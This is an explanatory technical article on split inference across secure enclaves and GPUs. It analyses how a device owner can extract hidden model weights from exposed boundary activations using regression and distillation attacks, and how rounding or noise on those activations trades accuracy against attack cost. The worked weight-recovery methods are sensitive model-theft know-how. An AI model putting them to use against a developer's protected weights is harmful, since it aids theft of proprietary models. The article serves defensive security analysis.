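# Rounding or Adding Noise to Exposed Activations to Protect Model Weights

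## What does an attacker see when a model is split between secure and open hardware?

Split inference runs a neural network on two processors, only one of which keeps its memory secret from the machine's owner. A neural network is a chain of layers, and most of the work in a layer is multiplying a list of numbers (a vector) by a large table of learned numbers, the weights. Learning the weights makes a model expensive. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft design for splitting language models, puts the computing bill for training a language model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that ships a model to its customers' machines therefore has a reason to hide at least some of the weights from them.

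Secure hardware is a region of a processor whose memory the device's owner cannot read. Such regions are also called trusted execution environments or enclaves, and Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are common examples. The layers that run there form the shielded part of the model. The other layers run on an open processor, usually a graphics chip (GPU), whose memory the owner can read. The two parts have to exchange intermediate values, and any that become visible in transit are called boundary activations. An attacker with enough boundary activations can work out the weights in the shielded part. One proposed defence is to round the activations coarsely or add random noise to them. Error that is introduced this way and never removed is called distortion, and it degrades the model's own answers as well as the attacker's data.

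### Why anyone splits a model

Developers run models on phones, cars and laptops to cut delay, save bandwidth and keep users' data at home, and rules in health care and finance often limit what may leave the device. Running a model on a user's device also exposes it to theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on the security of on-device models and found that about half of the proposed defences address model theft.

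Running the whole model inside the enclave is the obvious protection, but it is slow. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) measured one such system at up to 36.1 times the delay of an unprotected GPU, and *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports up to 50 times. Memory can be an even harder limit. The secure region on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap single-board computer, holds at most 16 megabytes, while a standard image classifier takes over 100, according to *MirrorNet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023).

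Running a model in an enclave is slow mostly because the work leaves the GPU, and the enclave itself adds comparatively little delay. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) timed a four-layer variant of Meta's language model LLaMA-2 on one desktop machine. The GPU alone produced 17.40 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, the CPU alone 2.23, and the CPU with everything inside the enclave 1.81. Splitting the work between the enclave and the GPU produced 8.44, about half the speed of the GPU alone.

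A GPU with its own secure mode would remove most of the reason to split a model, and such GPUs exist. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a 4 to 8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 in that mode. On the newer Blackwell chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of 1 to 3% with a well-configured system and 30 to 40% with stock software. Their employer sells confidential computing, but they ran paired tests on a single machine. The GPUs in both studies are data-centre chips. Much of the hardware already in use has no secure GPU mode, and mature support hardly extends beyond recent NVIDIA server chips, according to Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Splitting is therefore still worth considering for consumer devices and older servers.

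### One input, step by step

Take a language model with a few shielded layers in the middle. A user types a prompt, and the machine handles it as follows.

| Step | Where it happens | What the owner can read |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt becomes tokens, and each token a vector | Open processor | Everything |
| The early layers transform the vectors | Open processor | Their weights and every intermediate value |
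| A vector x enters the shielded part | Boundary | x, exactly |
| The shielded layers compute y from x | Secure hardware | Nothing |
| The vector y comes back out | Boundary | y, with whatever distortion the secure hardware has applied |
| The late layers turn y into the next token | Open processor | Their weights, every intermediate value and the answer |

An input-output pair is one vector x together with the y that comes out, and in a language model each token usually supplies one pair. Distortion belongs on y, the only value in the table that carries new information about the hidden weights. Distorting x would gain little because the owner's own processor computed it.

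Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five layouts according to what the secure hardware shields. Four of them shield the last layers, the first layers, a random selection of middle layers, or only the largest weights in each layer. The fifth shields just the nonlinear steps and gives the GPU the linear layers' weights, scrambled so that the secure hardware can still recover the right answer. In that layout the owner reads altered weights as well as activations, which is a different problem from the one in the table. In MirrorNet, the open part sends values into the enclave and only the final label comes out, but the developer has to train the two-branch network from scratch.

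### What the owner can do

The attacker is the device's owner or anyone who has taken over the device. Refael and colleagues assume an attacker who has unlimited physical access and full administrator rights, knows the model's architecture and the details of the protection, and can query the secure hardware without limit. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker records every value that crosses the boundary between secure and open hardware. Both assume the enclave itself is secure. Real attacks can read an enclave's secrets through power use, timing or chip flaws, but distorting the exposed activations does not affect those attacks.

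These threat models differ on whether the attacker follows the rules. Zhou and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" owner, who runs the system as designed and only watches, while Shen and colleagues allow tampering. This matters because an owner who tampers can replace the early layers' output in shared memory with any vector, and some vectors are far more revealing than others.

### Solving for a hidden linear layer

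Suppose the shielded part is one linear layer, y = Wx, where x has d entries and W is the hidden table of weights. Let d be 2, and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3). The owner does not know this. They see x = (1, 1) go in and y = (3, 2) come out, then x = (1, 2) go in and y = (4, 5) come out. Call the first row of W (a, b). The first entries of the two outputs give

a + b = 3
a + 2b = 4

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b = 1, so a = 2. For the second row (c, e), the second entries give c + e = 2 and c + 2e = 5, so e = 3 and c = −1. The two pairs therefore determine all four weights exactly.

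The same holds at any size. Each row of W has d unknowns, and every pair adds one equation to every row, so d pairs are enough however many rows there are, provided no input is a linear combination of the others. If the second input had been (2, 2), its equations would only have repeated the first pair's, doubled. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix X and the outputs are the columns of Y, then Y = WX, and W is Y times the inverse of X. An owner who tampers with the inputs can read W directly, since feeding in (1, 0) returns (2, −1), the first column of W, and feeding in (0, 1) returns the second.

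Solving for hidden weights in this way is a regression attack, and it needs little data. The widest layer input in GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 3,072 entries. At one pair per token and the split system's 8.44 tokens a second, collecting 3,072 pairs takes about six minutes. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same minimum of one pair per input entry. In practice, its attack used 16 times as many pairs as the largest dimension, because the inputs were nearly identical to one another, which made the solution sensitive to small errors. The estimated cost was still under one dollar at commercial prices. The target was encrypted inference, in which a remote server hides the weights with cryptography and the client sees activations, but the same algebra applies.

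Keeping only a piece of each weight matrix in the enclave does not protect the weights. Refael and colleagues consider a design that splits W into a small secret part and a large public part and adds the two results inside the secure hardware. They point out that an owner who sees the layer's input and output can solve for W, then subtract the public part to get the secret one.

### Why a nonlinear block calls for training instead

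Shielded parts often contain more than one layer, with a nonlinear function between them, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A two-layer block computes y = V·f(Ux), where U and V are hidden weights and f is the nonlinear function. Ux never leaves the secure hardware. Because V multiplies the output of f, which itself depends on U, the observed pairs of x and y cannot be rearranged into a linear system for the weights.

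The attacker can instead train a substitute, which is called a distillation attack. They set up a network of similar shape with random weights, feed it the recorded x vectors, and adjust it until its outputs match the recorded y vectors. *TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a weakness of designs that shield a few sensitive layers and return their outputs to open memory. Even without the returned outputs, an attacker may be able to restore much of the model's accuracy, since the exposed layers already do much of the processing. *MirrorNet* tested this by replacing the last layer of a small image classifier, LeNet-5, with random weights and retraining with 1% of the data. The network regained its original accuracy within 20 passes through that data. However, replacing one layer of a tiny network is much easier than replacing a block of several transformer layers.

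Recovering a nonlinear block usually requires training, but *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) computes the weights of a two-layer ReLU network directly from its inputs and outputs. The method needs double-precision outputs, which are accurate to about sixteen digits, and coarse rounding would remove that precision.

### Rounding and noise

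Rounding to B bits over a range from −R to R means cutting the range into 2^B equal cells and replacing each value with the middle of its cell. The width of a cell is the quantization step:

step = 2R / 2^B

A value can lie anywhere in its cell, so the rounding error falls between −step/2 and +step/2. If all errors in that range are equally likely, the average squared error, or variance, is step²/12. With R = 8 and 8 bits, the step is 0.0625 and a typical error is about 0.018. With 4 bits, the step is 1 and a typical error is about 0.29. Each bit removed doubles the step and quadruples the variance. The formula is an approximation that works well when the step is small compared with the spread of the values, and poorly when the values occupy only a few cells. Rounding also clips values beyond R to the edge of the range. Widening R reduces clipping but increases the step for all the other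 values.

With additive noise, the secure hardware adds a random number, commonly drawn from a normal distribution with a chosen variance, to each entry of y before releasing it. If the noise is fresh each time, an attacker can reduce it by repeating a prompt, since averaging n repetitions divides the noise variance by n. The secure hardware can prevent this by tying the noise to the input, so that a repeated input draws the same noise. Repeating a prompt doesn't help against rounding either, because the same input always gives the same rounded value.

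Rounding and noise both aim to introduce errors into the attacker's equations. In the two-by-two example, suppose noise changes the first output entry from 3 to 3.1. The equations become a + b = 3.1 and a + 2b = 4, and the attacker gets (2.2, 0.9), which is close to the true weights (2, 1). Now let the second input be (1, 1.1), nearly parallel to the first. Its true output entry is 3.1, so the equations become a + b = 3.1 and a + 1.1b = 3.1, and the solution is (3.1, 0), which is useless. The damage from a given distortion therefore depends heavily on how varied the inputs are. The attacker can collect many more than d input-output pairs and fit them all by least squares, so that the errors partly cancel.

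Unlike distortion, a removable mask is a random change to a boundary value that the secure hardware later undoes exactly. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) finds this pattern of masking, offloading and restoring throughout existing split systems.

### How to tell whether an attack has worked

Weight error is the gap between the recovered weights and the true ones, usually relative to the size of the true ones. Prediction error is the average squared difference between the outputs of the substitute and the hidden part on inputs that the attacker did not use for fitting. Prediction error can be zero even when the weights are wrong. For example, if every ordinary input to the example layer were a multiple of (1, 1), a table with rows (3, 0) and (0, 2) would give the same outputs as the true one, though its weights would be entirely wrong.

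For the model as a whole, task accuracy is the share of test questions that the stolen model gets right. Agreement, which Jagielski and colleagues call fidelity, is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. An attacker who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while one who wants to rehearse attacks on the original needs agreement. For language models the usual measure is perplexity, which reflects how much probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

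The last measure is the copy's quality after brief fine-tuning, meaning a little more training on a small amount of data. It deserves more weight than it usually gets. When Li and colleagues rebuilt GPT-2 from its activations, the recovered weights were mostly within 0.0001 to 0.01 of the originals by their metric, but perplexity on Wikipedia text was 47.92, against 21.11 for the original. At most six minutes of fine-tuning brought it down to 21.15. A defence that left the attacker with the 47.92 copy would have looked fairly effective if judged only before fine-tuning.

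These measures reflect two different goals. Exact weight recovery means obtaining the hidden weights themselves, up to changes that don't affect the network's output. Jagielski and colleagues explain that this allowance is unavoidable because reordering the units inside a ReLU network, or scaling up a unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing ones to match, leaves the output the same for every input. A functional copy behaves like the hidden part on ordinary inputs, whatever its weights. Zhou and colleagues give their attacker this second goal, and count the attack as a success when the copy's accuracy is within a small tolerance of the original's. This is the more sensible standard for a defence against theft, because a defence can ruin every estimate of the weights and still allow an attacker to make a good copy.

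No defence at the boundary can do better than the black-box floor, which is the best copy an attacker can make from final outputs alone. Zhang and colleagues' ideal is a model that sits entirely in the enclave and returns only labels. Copies stolen from the split designs they tested were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies stolen from that ideal, and copies of a model left entirely in the open were 4.24 times as accurate. Their attacker used exposed weights, public models and a limited number of queries, and did not need to solve for anything at the boundary.

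## How much accuracy does a distorted boundary cost?

When the secure hardware distorts y, the open layers that follow compute on slightly wrong numbers, and the error carries through to the output. The accuracy lost depends on how large the error is at the output and on how narrowly the right answer outscored the alternatives without the distortion.

### How an error travels through the later layers

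Let h be the exact boundary activation and δ the distortion, so that the open processor receives h + δ. The next layer applies some function f. For a small δ,

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + Jδ

Here J is the layer's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output entry changes with each input entry. The error leaving the layer is approximately Jδ, and each later layer multiplies the error it receives by its own Jacobian. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, use the same approximation to study how much of a user's prompt an outsider can reconstruct from a language model's activations. They justify it on the grounds that most operations in a language model are linear and the rest are close to linear over their usual inputs. The approximation fails once δ is about as large as the activations.

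Dozens of multiplications in a row could make an error explode or vanish. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, residual connections limit this. A layer with a residual connection adds its result to its input and passes on h + g(h). Its Jacobian is therefore I + G, where I leaves a vector unchanged and G is the Jacobian of g. After two such layers the error is

(I + G₂)(I + G₁)δ = δ + G₁δ + G₂δ + G₂G₁δ

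The original error δ reaches the end in full unless the other terms cancel it. How much those terms increase the total error depends on their direction. Suppose each of ten layers adds a new error a tenth as large as the one it receives. The total grows to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original size, if every addition points the same way as the existing error, but it grows by only 5% if every addition is at right angles to it.

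Transformers also normalize the vector before each step of computation, usually with RMS normalization, which divides it by r, the root-mean-square size of its entries. To first order, this turns δ into δ/r and removes the part of δ that points along h, because that part only changes the vector's length. The size of the noise therefore matters only relative to the size of the activations. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is minor if the entries are typically about 20 and very damaging if they are about 0.5. Large noise also increases r, an effect the first-order formula misses, so normalization shrinks the true signal, by about 30% when the noise is as large as the activations.

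Some designs keep separate pieces of the model in secure hardware, and each piece outputs values with its own error. If the errors are independent and average zero, their variances add at the output. Nine boundaries that each contribute a standard deviation of 0.5 therefore produce a total standard deviation of 1.5 rather than 4.5. A defender who goes from one boundary to four must halve the standard deviation at each to keep the total constant, which for rounding means one extra bit per value.

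### When an error flips an answer

A model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the highest one wins. The margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up. To first order, a distortion δ of the boundary activation changes the margin by w·δ, where w lists how fast the margin changes with each entry of the activation. If the entries of δ are independent with standard deviation σ, the change in the margin has standard deviation s = σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This change is approximately normal because it sums many small contributions. An answer with margin m flips when the change is below −m, which has probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

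For a margin of 2, this gives:

| Spread of the noise in the margin | Answers that flip |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 31% |

Each row has twice the spread of the one above, and removing a bit from a rounded activation also doubles the spread of its error. A developer who removes bits one at a time should therefore see almost no change in accuracy at first, then a steep loss within two or three bits.

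Margins vary across real questions. At a spread of 1, an answer with a margin of 0.2 flips 42% of the time, while one with a margin of 6 practically never does. Most flips happen on questions where the model was unsure, and some turn a wrong answer into a right one, so accuracy drops by less than the share of answers that change.

Long answers are more fragile because the model feeds each token it produces back in as input. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, about 37% of 200-token answers come out unchanged. Many changes swap one acceptable word for another, but a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

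### Why a few large channels spoil uniform rounding

In language models, a few activation values can be a hundred times larger than the rest, and uniform rounding needs a range wide enough to cover them. Suppose most entries lie between −2 and 2 and one equals 100. With a range of −100 to 100 and 8 bits, the step is 0.78 and the typical error is about 0.23, which is tolerable. With 4 bits, the step is 12.5 and every ordinary entry becomes either −6.25 or 6.25, which preserves only its sign. Without the large entry, the range could be −2 to 2, and 4 bits would give a step of 0.25 and a typical error of 0.07.

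*Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) compared number formats on the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and found a "near-total collapse" in fidelity with uniform integer rounding at 4 bits. Formats that use some bits for an exponent did better, because their steps are fine near zero and coarse for large values. In *ResCom*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rounded both the weights and the activations of Mistral-7B to 4 bits with no special treatment, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.5 to about 5,770.

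Clipping is the simplest remedy. With a range of −4 to 4, the 4-bit step is 0.5, but the entry of 100 is sent as 3.75. This works if the extreme values are accidental, and in language models they are not. In *Memory- and Latency-Constrained Inference of Large Language Models via Adaptive Split Computing*, Sung, Palakonda and colleagues (2025) found that only about 0.0005% of the activations at a split in Llama 2 13B, or one in 200,000, exceeded 100. Clipping just those values substantially lowered the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage.

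They therefore sent the large values exactly and rounded the rest, using a number of bits that varied from token to token. With at most 4 bits per rounded value, the 13B model scored 74.76% on HellaSwag, and with at most 3 bits it scored 62.92%. SmoothQuant, an older method that rescales channels, scored 46.75% at 4 bits and 25.65% at 3 bits. The comparison favors the split method because it rounds activations in only part of the model, while SmoothQuant rounds them throughout. The split method also has a drawback for a defender, because the owner would receive the large values undistorted.

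Per-channel scales avoid that by giving each channel its own range, which the developer can fix in advance from sample texts. In the example above, the channel that reaches 100 keeps a 4-bit step of 12.5 and a typical error of about 3.6, which is small relative to its magnitude, while the ordinary channels keep their step of 0.25. Per-channel scales help less when a channel is large only on certain tokens, because the rare large value still sets the range for that channel's values on all other tokens.

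Rotation is another remedy. The secure hardware multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix that preserves lengths but mixes the channels, and the open processor reverses the rotation after the rounding. In a vector of 4,096 entries, a lone 100 becomes a contribution of about 1.6 to every entry. Yang and colleagues list results for Llama 2 7B with weights and activations both at 4 bits:

| Treatment of large values | Perplexity |
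|---|---|
| None needed (16-bit original) | 5.47 |
| Channel scaling (SmoothQuant) | 15,100 |
| Channel scaling, rounding in groups of 128 | 7.49 |
| Rotation (QuaRot) | 6.15 |

All these remedies work by shrinking the errors on ordinary channels, and the owner receives the same cleaner values.

### What rounding costs in practice

The published measurements come from work on compressing activations or hiding a user's input from whoever runs the rest of the model. None of these experiments tested an attacker trying to recover the weights, so they measure only the loss of accuracy, not how well the distortion protects the weights.

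The experiment closest to distorting a single boundary comes from Sung, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Range Asymmetric Numeral Systems-Based Lightweight Intermediate Feature Compression for Split Computing*. They cut off-the-shelf Llama 2 models at one point, rounded the activations that crossed the cut, and ran the remaining layers without any retraining. They set the rounding range from the smallest and largest values, with no protection against large channels. The table gives accuracy in percent on four of their seven tasks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, ARC has school science questions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions. Guessing gets about 50% on BoolQ and 25% on the other three tasks.

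| Task | Model | Unrounded | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | 34.15 | 34.13 | 33.50 | 31.21 | 27.96 |
| MMLU | 13B | 41.28 | 42.04 | 41.91 | 33.30 | 24.57 |
| HellaSwag | 7B | 73.80 | 73.81 | 73.95 | 73.90 | 72.84 |
| HellaSwag | 13B | 77.25 | 77.29 | 76.44 | 63.93 | 47.40 |
| ARC | 7B | 53.24 | 53.67 | 53.84 | 48.63 | 44.11 |
| ARC | 13B | 64.59 | 64.16 | 63.14 | 62.20 | 39.68 |
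| BoolQ | 7B | 71.13 | 70.00 | 67.68 | 51.31 | 58.32 |
| BoolQ | 13B | 81.96 | 81.65 | 80.86 | 72.78 | 65.93 |

At 8 bits, no score on any of the seven tasks fell by more than 1.2 points. At 6 bits, most scores changed by no more than 1.5 points, but the 7B model lost 3.45 on BoolQ and the 13B model lost 3.80 on OpenBookQA, a science quiz. At 4 bits, the 13B model lost 8 points on MMLU and 13 on HellaSwag, and at 2 bits its MMLU score was no better than guessing. The margin calculation predicts roughly this pattern, with little change down to 6 bits and a steep loss below that.

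Rounding to 2 bits lowered the 7B model's HellaSwag score by 1 point and the 13B model's by 30. Sung, Im and colleagues infer that larger models encode finer detail, which coarse rounding destroys. A wider range of activation values in the 13B model would produce the same pattern.

Some of these numbers are weak evidence. The unrounded models scored 50.43% and 51.30% on Winogrande, a two-choice test, so they were already close to guessing and rounding could hardly lower their scores. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the 13B model scored higher at 4 bits (65.40%) than unrounded (64.00%). On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, the 13B model scored 64.85% unrounded, but it scored 78.07% in the experiment that sent large values exactly, even with 4-bit weights. The same research group ran both experiments and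 probably scored the test differently in each, so small gaps between the two sets of results mean little.

Image classifiers in the same work tolerated coarser rounding. ResNet-50 classified 74.52% of ImageNet photographs correctly at 8 bits, 74.19% at 4, 72.41% at 3 and 68.14% at 2. ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, stayed at about 71.3% from 8 bits to 4 and fell to 66.26% at 2.

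Yang and colleagues studied a harsher case, in which the model rounds activations at the input of every linear layer, 224 of them in Llama-3-8B. They started from a version of the model with 4-bit weights that a method called SERQ had already adjusted to limit rounding error, and then changed only the activation width:

| Activation bits | Perplexity, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|
| 16 | 6.499 |
| 8 | 6.503 |
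| 6 | 6.552 |
| 4 | 7.708 |

Going from 16 bits to 6 raised perplexity by less than 1%, and going from 6 to 4 raised it by 18%. Across the six language models tested at both widths, going from 8 bits to 4 raised perplexity by 5 to 20%. Rounding to 6 bits at 224 places thus did little harm once the model had been prepared for it, while careless 4-bit rounding at one place lowered Llama 2 13B's MMLU score by 8 points. How large values are treated probably matters more than the number of boundaries, at least down to 6 bits.

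Perplexity understates the harm to long calculations. On MMLU, where the model only has to pick a letter, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 62.13% at 16 bits to 54.69% at 4 bits. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, it fell from 47.69% to 23.96%. Rounding the weights accounts for some of both losses, but the larger drop on GSM8K is consistent with errors compounding during a calculation.

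### What added noise costs in practice

Fan and Wang added Gaussian noise with a fixed variance per entry to the output of the fifth block of two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Falcon3-1B. The remaining blocks then generated answers from the noisy output. OpenAI's larger model GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria, including correctness, completeness and clarity. The table gives the average grades for general and medical questions.

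| Noise variance | Qwen, general | Qwen, medical | Falcon, general | Falcon, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.16 | 2.58 | 2.47 | 2.28 |
| 0.001 | 3.14 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 1.79 |
| 0.01 | 3.07 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

On general questions, grades fell slowly up to a variance of 0.1 and then collapsed at a variance of 1, although the noise's standard deviation was only about three times larger. At that variance, one model answered a question about why some people enjoy being scared by discussing whether an investment would be profitable. Grades on medical questions fell earlier, with Falcon's dropping by half a point between the two weakest noise settings.

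The grades are noisy. Qwen's score for correctness on general questions rose from 2.05 to 2.49 as the variance of the added noise went from 0.0001 to 0.01. The added noise is unlikely to have caused this improvement, so differences of a few tenths are weak evidence of a real effect. The variances also apply only to these models at this layer. The effect of normalization implies that a model with larger activations would tolerate more noise.

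Fan and Wang also compared two ways of zeroing 90% of the entries. Qwen averaged 1.62 on general questions when they zeroed the smallest entries, and 2.34 with their own method, which uses the Jacobian of the early layers to choose which entries to keep. So zeroing the same share of entries can reduce accuracy by quite different amounts, depending on which entries are zeroed. Falcon, however, scored about 0.5 with either method.

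### How much accuracy does training win back?

A network trained only on exact activations has not learned to handle distorted ones. The developer can train it with the distortion in place, rounding the boundary activation or adding noise to it in each training pass, so that the later layers learn to rely on features that survive. Rounding needs a workaround because training depends on how small changes in input affect the output, and most tiny changes don't affect a rounded value. The usual fix is to round in the forward pass and send gradients back through the rounding step unchanged.

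In an early test, described in *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021) added noise at the split to stop a server from reconstructing users' images. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) while adding noise from the Laplace distribution. Accuracy was 98.19% at a noise scale of 0.1, 98.00% at 0.2 and 98.24% at 0.5, so the noise had no visible effect on accuracy, but MNIST is an easy task. The same paper cites an earlier experiment on heart traces in which noise at the split cut accuracy from 98.9% to roughly 90%.

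When the noise has a fixed size during training, the layers before the split can also learn to produce larger activations, which makes the noise relatively smaller. The digit experiment did not limit how large the activations could grow.

*All Rivers Run to the Sea* (Niu, Ali and colleagues, 2024) closes the loophole with Delta, a system for hiding users' data from a cloud GPU. Secure hardware computes the first layer of an image classifier and splits the result in two. It keeps a compact main part, which holds over 95% of the information, and feeds it to a small secret model. It scales down the remainder if its length exceeds a set limit, adds Gaussian noise, and keeps only the sign of each entry. It sends these one-bit values to a large model on the GPU, then adds the two models' scores to get the answer.

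For comparison, Niu and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-18, with noise on the whole activation. Both versions met the same privacy budget, a formal limit on how much the released values can reveal about any one input:

| Test | Noise on the remainder only | Noise on the whole activation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.4% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet | 65.9% | 34.4% |

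Both columns come from networks trained with the noise present, so training did not restore the accuracy of the version that distorted everything. Delta does well largely because its answer barely depends on the distorted values. Niu and colleagues report that the small secret model alone comes close to the original network's accuracy, with about 9% as much arithmetic as the large model on the GPU. This works well for image classifiers, but nobody has shown that a language model can be split as effectively.

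*Bit-by-Bit* (2026) trains language models with very coarse rounding. It lowers the precision in stages and splits each troublesome channel into two halves, which narrows the range that rounding has to cover. With 2-bit weights throughout, one set of four scores was 0.84, 0.51, 0.75 and 0.30 with 16-bit activations, and 0.81, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.30 with 2-bit ones. In the weakest set, the scores dropped from 0.20, 0.32, 0.50 and 0.17 to 0.11, 0.29, 0.40 and 0.16. Training can therefore sometimes make 2-bit activations nearly as good as 16-bit ones, whereas Llama 2 13B without such training scored at chance level on MMLU with 2-bit activations. However, the 2-bit weights had already lowered accuracy, so these results do not show that a full-precision model could keep its quality with a 2-bit boundary.

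Repairing a model after rounding takes less computation than retraining it, but the repair may need information that a defender has to withhold. Yang and colleagues fitted a small correction to each attention layer of the 4-bit Llama-3-8B. It lowered perplexity from 7.708 to 7.147, nearly half of the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit activations, and raised the GSM8K score from 23.96% to 36.16%. The correction's input is the rounding error, the exact value minus the rounded one. In a split model only the secure hardware has that error, and sending it out would undo the distortion. The correction uses only a 32-number summary of the error at each layer, but sending that summary would still give the owner extra information about the exact output. Yang and colleagues also tried a correction of the same size that used only the rounded values, which are all the open processor would have. It raised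 perplexity from 7.708 to 8.327.

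## How many more observations does distortion force on a regression attack?

An attacker can still fit a linear layer's weights by least squares when the outputs are distorted, but needs more input-output pairs. For Gaussian inputs, an exact formula gives the number of pairs needed, and it implies that about twice as many as without distortion are enough for a copy as accurate as the defended model.

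### The expected error of a fitted layer

Each output entry of a linear layer depends on its own row of weights, so the attacker can fit the rows one at a time and use the same recorded inputs for all of them. Let w be one row, with d weights. Write the n recorded inputs as the rows of a table X and the matching output entries as a list y. Then

y = Xw + e

where e lists the distortion on each pair. Assume for now that the distortions average zero, have variance σ², and are independent of the inputs and of each other. A least-squares fit uses the weights ŵ that minimize the sum of squared differences between Xŵ and y:

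ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe

The estimate is the true row plus a weighted sum of the distortions, and the covariance of that sum is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹.

Now give the true layer and the copy a new input x₀ from the same source. Their outputs differ by (ŵ − w)·x₀, and the average square of this difference is σ² times the average of x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, then XᵀX has a Wishart distribution, and the average of its inverse is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). The average of x₀x₀ᵀ is Σ. Multiplying the two averages gives the identity matrix divided by n − d − 1, and the identity's d diagonal entries add up to d. So, for any n above d + 1,

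expected prediction error = σ²d / (n − d − 1)

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, proved the formula this way and checked it on simulated data with five inputs. With Gaussian inputs, the average error over 20,000 simulated training sets was within 0.5% of the formula's value at every sample size.

A copy's expected error on the recorded inputs is σ²d/n, a standard result that *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) cites. The expected error is larger on new inputs because some of them point in directions that the recorded inputs barely covered.

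### Why tolerable noise adds so few pairs

With n = 2d + 1 pairs, the denominator is d and the expected prediction error is exactly σ². The defended model already has an error of variance σ² on every output entry, so an attacker can replace the shielded layer with the copy and send the late layers values that are off by the same amount. Without distortion the attacker would need d pairs, so noise that the product can tolerate adds only d + 1 more.

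With more pairs, the attacker's copy becomes more accurate than the product, because the copy has no noise in it. The table shows what the attack requires for a layer with 4,096 inputs, the width of the smallest LLaMA-2 model. The times assume the 8.44 tokens per second that Nayan and colleagues measured on a split system.

| Copy's error variance | Pairs needed | Pairs for d = 4,096 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
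| σ² | 2d + 1 | 8,193 | 16 minutes |
| σ²/2 | 3d + 1 | 12,289 | 24 minutes |
| σ²/10 | 11d + 1 | 45,057 | 1.5 hours |
| σ²/100 | 101d + 1 | 413,697 | 14 hours |

Against this attack, it does not help to make the noise large in directions that the late layers ignore and small in directions where they are sensitive. If S is the covariance of the noise across the output entries, the covariance of the copy's error is S times d/(n − d − 1), so it has the same shape. At n = 2d + 1 pairs the two covariances are equal. The error in the margin between the best and second-best answers then has the same spread, and the copy flips about as many answers as the defended model does. Training the late layers to tolerate noise does not help either, because the owner has those layers and can attach them to the copy.

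The match is imperfect for two reasons. The copy's weights are wrong in a fixed way, so its errors repeat on similar inputs, whereas fresh noise varies from token to token. A little fine-tuning can also reduce a fixed error, as it did for the copy of GPT-2 that Li and colleagues extracted.

The other reason applies when late layers have learned to expect rounded values. The attacker then has to round the copy's outputs too, which adds rounding error to the copy's estimation error. The total variance is about 2σ² at 2d + 1 pairs and about 1.1σ² at 11d + 1 pairs. Matching such a defended model therefore takes roughly ten times the minimum number of pairs instead of twice the minimum. For d = 4,096, recording them still takes under two hours.

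None of this conflicts with the use of noisy linear equations in cryptography, where the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number.

### What each removed bit costs the attacker

The excess pairs are those beyond d + 1. For a fixed target error ε, the formula gives

n − d − 1 = σ²d / ε

Each bit removed quadruples σ² and therefore the excess pairs. Suppose the outputs have variance 1, the rounding range is −4 to 4, and the attacker wants a copy whose error variance is 1% of the output variance. For d = 4,096:

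| Bits | Step | Noise variance | Excess pairs | Total pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.00008 | 33 | 4,130 | 8 minutes |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.0013 | 533 | 4,630 | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.021 | 8,533 | 12,600 | 25 minutes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.083 | 34,133 | 38,200 | 1.3 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 136,533 | 141,000 | 4.6 hours |

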